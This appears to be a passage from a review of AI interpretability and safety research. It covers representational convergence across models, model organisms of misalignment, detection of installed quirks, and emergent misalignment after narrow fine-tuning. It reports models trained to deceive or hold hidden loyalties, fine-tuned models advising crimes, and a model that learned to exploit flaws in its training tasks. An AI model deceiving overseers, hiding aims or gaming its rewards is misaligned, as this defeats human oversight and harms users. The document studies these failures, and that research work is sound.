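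A developer can't get an independent check on a model simply by using another company's model to grade it. Kim and colleagues used the answers of some models to grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had given the same one. They tended to overrate models from their own company or family the most, but they overrated unrelated models too.

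### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that common demands make capable models in general alike. They suggest that because photographs, captions and other kinds of data all come from the same world, networks trained on any of them move towards the same statistical model of that world as they improve. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things. The hypothesis concerns representations, the patterns of activation that a model produces for its inputs, and doesn't require any copying of weights.

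"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, data and training task. It grouped the models by their performance on new visual tasks, then measured how much the models in each group agreed about which images were most similar. Agreement was highest among the models that performed best.

They also gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions, and checked whether both kinds of model placed the same items close together. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely. A vision model and a language model trained entirely separately can't have inherited this similarity from a common ancestor.

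CLIP, a vision model trained on images together with text, matched the language models especially well. Fine-tuning CLIP only to classify images weakened the match. The fine-tuned version had inherited CLIP's weights, so inheritance alone did not preserve the similarity once the training objective changed.

### Whether harder tasks leave fewer solutions

Huh and colleagues explain the trend partly with an argument that Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins call the contravariance principle. An easy task has many solutions, so two networks that succeed at it may have little in common. Networks that succeed at a harder task are more likely to share a solution, because there are fewer of them. Training a model on many tasks has a similar effect, because fewer representations work for all of them.

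Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 representations would solve one task and that each further task rules out nine-tenths of those remaining. Two more tasks would leave ten. In practice, a representation that suits one task often suits another, so the number should fall more slowly. Huh and colleagues add that larger models can represent more of the possible solutions. If there is a best solution, two large models are more likely to reach it than two small ones that can only approximate it in different ways.

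The argument applies only to models that succeed. A task that is too hard for two models doesn't force them to share a solution, because neither has found one. This may be why the language models in Usama and Chang's study were more alike on mathematics problems that were easy for them than on hard ones.

Tasks also can't rule out solutions that perform equally well. The clock and pizza algorithms both reach perfect accuracy, so adding more sums of the same kind wouldn't eliminate either. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show this with a very simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The first half can stretch its internal numbers in some direction, and the second half can undo the stretching, so the output stays the same.

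The researchers trained pairs of these networks from separate random weights. In ordinary training, none of the 48 pairs met their standard for agreeing on neighbours or distances, however many examples the networks trained on. When they added weight decay, which penalises large weights, the pairs agreed reliably with about 4,000 examples or more.

The problem was less severe in more realistic networks. Shi and colleagues also trained image classifiers without weight decay, and all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours after training on 250,000 images. The contravariance principle is therefore a reason to expect similar solutions to demanding tasks, but researchers still have to find out whether several solutions would work equally well.

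### How much of the trend survived recalibration

Larger models can look more alike by chance for two reasons. CKA, the measure of similarity between whole layers, can be high for unrelated layers if they have many activations. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. This takes 144 comparisons for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models, so the larger pair has more opportunities to match by chance.

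Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both. They shuffled the inputs to one model, so that pictures no longer went with their captions, and recorded the best match between layers. They repeated this many times to find a threshold that chance matches rarely exceed. They then set real scores at or below the threshold to 0 and rescaled higher scores so that a perfect match stayed at 1. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.2.

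They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with captions. Before the correction, CKA correlated with the language model's ability at 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose consistently with model size. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, but the distances between those neighbours did not match across models. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models' representations increasingly match in which items are close together.

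*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) replied that the agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods. It used a minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest network of links that connects all the items in a model. After the same correction, better models still shared more links, though the lengths of the links agreed much less. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree is only weak evidence of agreement beyond local neighbourhoods.

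In October, Shi and colleagues also questioned the correction itself. They measured how closely CKA followed the size of the language model in four families, using the best match between layers:

| Language model family | Correlation with size before correction | Correlation with size after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
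| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The threshold depends mainly on the layers with the highest chance similarity, which may not be the layers with the best real match. If chance similarity grows quickly in one layer, the correction can cancel a real increase in another. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, either in the middle of the models or at the end, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families. But this result depended on how they prepared the activations. With a different standard method, the trend for BLOOMZ in the middle layers reversed from 0.70 to −1.00. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also had only three sizes each. Shi and colleagues conclude that it remains open whether whole representations become more alike.

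All these groups found that better language models match vision models more closely in which items they place near each other. How fine-grained the match is depends on the models. Shi and colleagues measured how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the models shared as the number of pictures increased from 256 to 16,384. With more pictures, the nearest ones are more alike, so models have to make finer distinctions to share the same neighbours.

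The typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, still above chance, which fell from about 0.04 to 0.0006. The overlap between two vision models fell by a little more than half, and between Pythia models that differed only in their random seed it hardly fell at all. The models with more in common thus agreed in finer detail, even without copied weights. However, there were only four Pythia pairs, and Tang and colleagues found that some published Pythia models are less independent than their different seeds suggest.

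Other critics object to the claim about reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similar activations don't establish what they represent. The evidence fits the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the theory behind the Platonic hypothesis assumes each kind of data records events without losing information, whereas a caption leaves out most of a picture. Bangachev and colleagues add that measured similarity depends on the data researchers use to test the models.

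The weaker claim, that a common demand produces similar useful structures, is enough for extrapolation. If it is true, researchers can expect those structures in unrelated models without deciding whether the models represent reality. But neither agreement about which inputs are neighbours nor a high centered kernel alignment (CKA) establishes that two models share a mechanism.

### How far each explanation reaches

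Descent and selection support predictions about different models. In the likelihood ratio example, if one model has a feature that only 1% of unrelated models have, a close relative has an 80% chance of having it too. This includes features that nobody wanted, such as an odd association between numbers and owls. A model from another lineage still has a 1% chance, so the finding is almost no help in predicting whether it has the feature.

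A feature that training strongly favors may be present in 95% of unrelated models. Researchers who find it in one model and can explain why the task requires it then have reason to expect it in models from any company. This reasoning covers only what the task requires, so they could predict that another model has an induction circuit, but not which heads form it.

Shared training data falls between common descent and common selection pressure. A misconception from a popular collection of web pages may appear in many unrelated models trained on those pages, but there is no reason to expect it in a model trained on other text.

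A prediction based on common descent can fail if fine-tuning removes the inherited feature. A prediction based on common selection pressure can fail even for a model trained from scratch, if its developers set a different task or choose an architecture that makes another solution easier, as fixed attention did for the pizza algorithm.

Descent and selection often act together. If two related models continue to train on text that an inherited circuit helps predict, the circuit is unlikely to disappear. A researcher can then be especially confident of finding it in a third relative trained in the same way. But because the three models share an ancestor, they are not independent evidence about whether other lineages have the circuit.

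### Comparisons that would separate them

To separate the explanations, researchers need to vary copied weights and training demands independently:

| | Training rewards the mechanism | Training does not reward it |
|---|---|---|
| **Copied weights** | Descent and selection both predict it | Only descent predicts it |
| **Separate weights** | Only selection predicts it | Neither predicts it |

Most studies of fine-tuning fall in the top-left cell of the table. The circuit that tracks objects in boxes survived in three descendants of Llama-7B, but it also remained useful to them, so either common descent or common selection pressure could explain its survival. Experiments on subliminal learning come closer to the right-hand column, because no ordinary task requires a model to connect lists of numbers with a favourite animal. Copies of one trained model passed on such preferences far more often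 than separately trained models did.

A fuller test would follow one mechanism through all four conditions. For the induction circuit, researchers could fine-tune copies of a model on text without repeated names or phrases, where the circuit is of little use, and train new models on the same text. They could also train both kinds on ordinary text. If the copies quickly lost the circuit without repetition, its presence in a family of related models would depend on its continued usefulness as well as on descent. If the copies kept it but the new models never formed it, inheritance could preserve it even when it was of little use. The result would depend on how long the copies trained, so researchers would have to test them at several points.

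Relatives that never faced a demand can also help show whether that demand produced a trait. Darwin noted that the gaps between the skull bones of young mammals help them through the birth canal, but that young birds and reptiles, which only have to break out of an egg, have the gaps too. Sober explains that the ancestors of mammals therefore probably had the gaps before live birth evolved. The same reasoning would apply to a circuit that helps a chat model refuse dangerous requests. If the base model and its other descendants have the circuit but were never trained to refuse, then training the chat model to refuse did not create the circuit, though it may have strengthened it.

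Researchers could measure the effect of shared data by adding an invented fact, such as the length of a river that doesn't exist, to the training text of some models. Pressure for accuracy can't produce the invented number, so models that share it must have learned it from the text, inherited it from a model that did, or picked it up from another model's output. Researchers could tell these apart by controlling which models saw the text, which had copied weights, and which trained on another model's answers.

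Outsiders can often compare only the outputs of commercial models. They could remove the question from a multiple-choice test and ask each model to choose an answer anyway. Bradley did this with GPT-4o, which still strongly preferred some answers to others. With no question there is no correct answer, so pressure to be accurate is less likely to explain why two models prefer the same option. Researchers could shuffle the options to remove the effect of position, then test whether models with a known common ancestor agree more than models that share only training data. If they did, unusually high agreement between two commercial models would be a reason to suspect copied weights.

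## How far AI model organisms represent other AI models

AI safety researchers often can't study the failure that worries them because no existing model clearly shows it. Some therefore train a model to show it and study that model. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, calls such models "model organisms", a term from biology. A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Hubinger's group was mainly concerned with systems that deceive the people who train or operate them, and wrote that there was almost no strong empirical evidence about such systems.

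Hubinger's group proposed giving a model the trait they wanted to study, much as medical researchers give mice a disease. Common descent is no reason to expect a trait created this way to share a mechanism with the same trait in another model, because neither model inherited it from a shared ancestor.

Hubinger's group expected model organisms to be more informative the more realistic they were. If researchers have to push a model hard to make it deceive, they learn only that deception is possible. If a model deceives even though its developers followed normal practice and tried to prevent it, that is evidence about how likely the failure is. One commenter replied that researchers learn little about what a model is inclined to do if they supply any of the behaviour themselves.

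Hubinger's group also described in the proposal how a broader conclusion might be drawn. Suppose researchers build many models that behave well in training and misbehave after release, and ordinary safety training removes the misbehaviour from all of them. The group would count this as evidence that such failures are unlikely in practice, though they did not expect that result. The inference assumes that a deliberately trained behaviour is about as easy to remove as one that arises by itself.

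### What each kind can represent

Researchers now use "model organism" for AI models with very different histories. For three kinds of model organism, the table shows what each can represent (its target) and which other models the results might apply to (its scope).

| Kind of AI model organism | Example | Target | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained model | Google's Gemma models | Any mechanism that ordinary training produces | Its descendants, and models with similar training |
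| Knockout | A chat model that never had training to refuse harmful requests | The effect of the missing training | Models whose usual training includes a similar stage |
| Disease model | A model trained to have a secret loyalty | One behaviour | Models in which the same mechanism produces that behaviour |

A normally trained model is the closest equivalent of the fruit fly, because researchers did not choose its mechanisms.

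A knockout model, named after mice in which researchers have disabled a gene, is a model trained without some of its usual training. Comparing it with the ordinary version of the same model shows what the omitted training does in that model. Another company's model may depend less on that training, just as mice can live without some genes that humans need.

Disease models have the least certain representational scope. A mouse with a mutated *SOD1* gene becomes paralysed, as patients with ALS do, but most patients' paralysis has a different cause. Likewise, a model trained to deceive may differ internally from one that began to deceive without being deliberately trained to. Researchers also build some AI model organisms as worst cases, to test whether a safety technique works even on them. Success on these carries over to real models only if real models are easier to handle.

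### The same quirk, installed in seven ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way researchers install a behaviour in a model affects how easily they can find it afterwards. They trained 61 small models, each to have one of three harmless quirks: treating eight false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian dishes whenever the conversation was about food, or bringing up submarines whenever it was about the military. Each model was trained from one of two base models, OLMo2-1B or Gemma-3-1B, which have about a billion weights each.

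The team used three basic kinds of training:

- imitating example conversations that show the quirk;
- reading documents, such as invented news articles, that contain it;
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers.

They ran each kind with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which makes six methods. For the seventh and most realistic method, they altered part of the data from OLMo's original DPO stage, so that the model would acquire the quirk along with the rest of its ordinary training. They adjusted the training until nearly all models with the same quirk and base model showed the quirk at a rate within 6 percentage points of the realistic version's.

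They then tried to discover each quirk from the model's activations on unrelated prompts. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They also made 96 models by distillation, giving each student a different base model from its teacher to rule out subliminal learning. The table shows how often the activation oracle led to the right quirk.

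| How the model got its quirk | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, realistic method only | 10.8% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained by DPO | 5.6% |

Models made with the realistic method had the lowest or second-lowest scores for almost every quirk and base model, both with the activation oracle and with steering. The Italian food quirk was an exception when tested with the logit lens, which translates activations directly into the words they make more likely.

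Few other patterns were consistent. The ranking of the methods from easiest to hardest depended on the quirk and sometimes on the base model. Adding unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two of eight comparisons, made it easier in two and had little effect in four. Models trained on newly written data for the submarine quirk were generally harder to read than the originals, although they mentioned submarines equally often. Changing only the order of the training examples made little difference, but the team tested this only on the cake quirk.

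These differences don't prove that the models produce a quirk by different mechanisms, because the tools may partly detect side effects of the training. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that artificial training data has an unnatural style that leaves a mark on the model. A student learns from its teacher's ordinary-sounding answers, so it may acquire the quirk without the mark. If so, a tool that works on a typical AI model organism may be detecting the mark, which a model with a naturally acquired quirk would lack.

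The tools also worked best when researchers could compare a model with its parent, which lacked the quirk. Outsiders can rarely do this with frontier models, the most capable of their time, because companies usually keep the weights secret. The Lottery models were tiny and their quirks harmless, so the experiment doesn't show how well the tools would find deception in a large model.

### Damage from artificial training

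Training a model to show one behaviour can damage it in other ways. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a 2026 research note, tested several published collections of AI model organisms. Most of the models had less consistent preferences than their parent models, and many followed instructions less well.

Some model organisms also recited their training data. AuditBench is a collection of models with hidden behaviours, and its developers trained some of them on documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. The Arcadia team collected 18,584 outputs from models of this kind, and 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer even though the prompts didn't mention either. In a sample of 300 such outputs, 41% had no connection to the prompt.

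Commenters disputed part of this evidence. One of AuditBench's developers explained that they had trained the models without step-by-step reasoning, which probably accounts for the broken reasoning the Arcadia team also found. The developers had also obtained their main results with a different set of models, based on Llama. Another commenter was not surprised that a model trained to be poetic or humorous follows precise instructions less well.

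These are fair objections to the claim of general damage, but they don't account for the recited documents. A model with a real hidden aim would have no such documents to recite, so an auditing method that benefits from them would seem more effective than it is. An independent research team replied that it had found similar leaks in many other public AI model organisms.

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined whether damage to a model's general abilities changes what researchers find in it. They took 80 published models that follow a hidden rule, for example about whether to buy a car, and retrained them with DPO instead of imitation. The originals had kept 86% of their parent's score for chat quality but only 47% of its score for natural reasoning. Retraining raised both scores significantly, and the models whose general abilities improved most were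 those whose rule became easier to recover with the logit lens.

Wang's team found the same pattern in 19 of the Lottery models. The more general knowledge a model had kept, the better the logit lens revealed its quirk (a correlation of 0.76). The two teams mean different things by realism, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the Lottery's main result, that more realistic training often made quirks harder to find. Arcadia Alignment distinguish realistic training, which could plausibly occur when a company develops a model, from realistic behaviour, which a company could plausibly release in a model. Szablewski's team made the training more realistic, while Wang's team measured how normally the finished models behaved. Szablewski's team had also found an exception to their main result when they used the logit lens.

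Damage to a model can also go with either easier or harder detection. Wang and colleagues trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B to let a patient's gender, age or race bias their medical answers, then read the models' activations with the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. Among models with a race bias, the lens revealed more of the bias in those that had kept more medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but among models with a gender bias, it revealed less in those that had kept more chat quality (−0.40). These are correlations, so something else about the training could explain them.

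Researchers can reduce the damage. Wang's team recommends DPO over imitation, and then moving the trained model part of the way back to its parent by averaging their weights:

new weights = (1 − *q*) × parent's weights + *q* × trained weights

A *q* of 1 leaves the model unchanged, and a *q* of 0 gives the parent. In one model with an age bias, lowering *q* to 0.8 left the bias as frequent as before. Lowering *q* further restored more of the model's medical accuracy, but at 0.6 the bias became too rare for the model to be useful.

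Mixing in other data helps only if it resembles what the model would write itself. Wang's team found that adding general chat data made the models' reasoning less like their parent's in all six comparisons. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) instead mixed in the original model's own answers to ordinary questions, which prevented most of the loss of ability in Qwen3-32B while keeping the trained behaviour. Answers to the same questions from another company's model did not help. When they added the model's own answers only after the main training, its abilities recovered but the trained behaviour weakened.

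A model that has kept its abilities is a better test subject, but its behaviour may still come from a mechanism that ordinary training would never create. Researchers are therefore particularly interested in misbehaviour that appears without direct training.

### Emergent misalignment across families and sizes

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including advice to commit crimes. This effect, which they called emergent misalignment, occurred in 20% of answers to eight questions they had selected and 6% of answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Training on the same code mostly did not have this effect if the examples presented it as material for a security course.

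Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on many models, so it is a good test of how far a result from one model applies to others. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and tried it on 12 open models from four families, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and counted an effect only if the insecure-code copy was significantly worse.

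Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect in both training runs. Three more showed it in one run, and the other seven in neither. Larger models tended to be more affected (a correlation of 0.67). Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models worse on the team's questions about harm, deception and similar matters, and this effect had a correlation of 0.90 with size. But medical advice is closer to those questions than code is, so this result requires less generalisation.

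The 13 models in the correlation for code are weaker evidence about size than 13 independent models would be, because some of them are related. They include DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version, as well as two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The pattern also depends on a few very large models, which differ from the smaller ones in more than size.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 sets of data and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. If a model misbehaves in a share *r* of its answers before training and *r*′ afterwards, its score is

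(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

For example, a rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The table shows each model's average. Each model's name includes its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

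None of these models has more than 70 billion weights, so much larger models could show a stronger effect. Each score in the table comes from a single training run per dataset. The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least affected. Newer models may be more resistant, but Qwen3.8's result could also be due to the fine-tuning method. The team used LoRA, which in this model's unusual architecture left many of the components that combine information from different tokens unchanged.

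How researchers measure emergent misalignment also affects which models they find it in. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, trained four models of 27 to 32 billion weights on insecure code, and the models' answers averaged 28 out of 100 for harmfulness. Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent effect in models of that size, but they subtracted the effect of training on secure code.

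Two models can also have the same overall rate of misalignment but misbehave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that gave misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions equally often. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' scores for at least one kind of misbehaviour differed by more than 0.2, most often for deception. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's questions but increased discrimination.

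Narrow training on harmful examples can therefore cause broader misbehaviour in several model families and across a wide range of sizes. Researchers have to establish for each model how strong the effect is, what kind of misbehaviour it involves and whether insecure code is enough to cause it.

### One direction or several

If the same internal change caused emergent misalignment in every model, researchers could study it in one and look for it in the others. Anna Soligo and colleagues proposed something like this in 2025. They found a direction in a model's activations that separated misaligned answers from others, and they could use it to increase or reduce misalignment. The directions from models trained on different kinds of data were very similar, with similarity scores mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite.

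In August 2026, Li and colleagues showed that this agreement does not extend to all training data. They used Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. For each model, they fine-tuned copies on different data and compared the resulting directions. They also rewrote the bad medical advice as computer code without changing its content.

| Base model | Training data compared | Average similarity |
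|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |

In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, removing the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the code-trained model's direction increased them to 15.3%. A safety technique based on the code-trained model would therefore have made the medical model worse.

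The two models started with identical weights. They did not inherit a common direction of misalignment, because each became misaligned only after their lineages split, and their training differed. A researcher who knew only that the models were closely related and shared the same bad behaviour would probably have expected the same mechanism.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) had presented evidence of a shared structure a month earlier. Nadaf looked for the structure in one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful training. The model read identical answers twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once as careful. The difference in its activations shows how it represents the speaker rather than the text. Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference for each of four subjects, including code. The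 four sets overlapped far more than chance would explain (0.513 against 0.0008, where 1 is complete overlap).

Nadaf then tested whether this set of directions, called a subspace, causes emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning normally led to 27.7% misaligned answers. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate fell to zero, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

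This is strong evidence that the subspace matters in this model, but removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data. The procedure may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character, rather than something specific to emergent misalignment. Waiting until after fine-tuning to remove the subspace eliminated about a third of the misaligned answers, so other parts of the model may also contribute by then.

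Nadaf also reports that three models fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports changed in very similar directions (0.90, against 0.11 for random changes). This agrees with Li's results for advice. Nadaf could not test Li's finding about code, because in these experiments insecure code led to misaligned answers no more often than the same code presented as teaching material.

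The two studies are partly compatible. Two directions in the same subspace can be perpendicular, like north and east on a map. Training on code and training on advice might move the model in different directions within a subspace that the base model already had. This would not by itself explain why removing the code direction made the advice model worse. Nobody has checked whether Li's directions lie in such a subspace, and the two studies used different base models.

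If a subspace exists before fine-tuning, copies of the model can inherit it. Common descent would then explain why the three advice models have it, but they would count as only one independent case for judging whether other base models have it too. Nadaf cites one result from outside this model, in which Drake and Eberstadt removed a similar structure during training in models of two other sizes and misalignment fell in both.

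### From a small open model to a frontier model

A small open model and a frontier model from another company usually share no copied weights, so to expect shared mechanisms, researchers have to rely on similar training or on having seen the same result in many different models.

Emergent misalignment has some support of the second kind. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice affected all 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's open models, and fine-tuning on insecure code affected GPT-4o, which was a frontier model when Betley's team tested it. If a company fine-tuned a current frontier model on harmful advice and took no precautions, it would be reasonable to expect broad misbehaviour and test for it. Results from the small models would not show how often it would occur, and because Gemma-4-31B was resistant, we shouldn't assume that newer models react as older ones did.

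A negative result in a small model is weaker evidence. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which training on insecure code had this effect on GPT-4o but not on Qwen3-32B. Anyone who had tested only Qwen would have missed the problem.

Internal details are the least likely to carry over between models. A direction found in one model may not work even in its sibling, and a tool that finds a quirk in one small model may miss the same quirk in another. Researchers can still use small models to decide what to check in a frontier model, such as whether it also represents reckless and careful speakers in a way that spans many subjects.

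Further experiments could show how widely such findings apply. Researchers could repeat Nadaf's experiment in base models from separate lineages, including models that insecure code reliably misaligns. If removing the subspace prevented misalignment from both code and advice in most of them, it would be reasonable to expect the same in an unexamined lineage. Researchers could also compare models of different sizes from one family, using the same data and several training runs, to separate the effect of size from differences between families. For disease models, they could install one behaviour by several unrelated methods and rely mainly on findings that recur in all of them.

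Researchers can test more directly whether findings carry over by fine-tuning frontier models themselves. Companies such as OpenAI let customers fine-tune some models without seeing the weights, which is how outsiders tested GPT-4o. Researchers could use small models to predict, for example, how often and in what way a frontier model will misbehave, publish the prediction, and then fine-tune the frontier model to check it. Only the company, or someone it gives access to the weights, could check a prediction about the mechanism. A record of successes and failures would show which kinds of finding carry over from small models.

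Developers could also compare AI model organisms with misalignment that arises in more ordinary training. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model became broadly misaligned after it learned to exploit flaws in its tasks during the kind of reinforcement learning that companies use to develop products. If the structure that Nadaf found in a small model also accounted for misalignment in such a case, researchers would have a much better reason to study this misalignment in small models.
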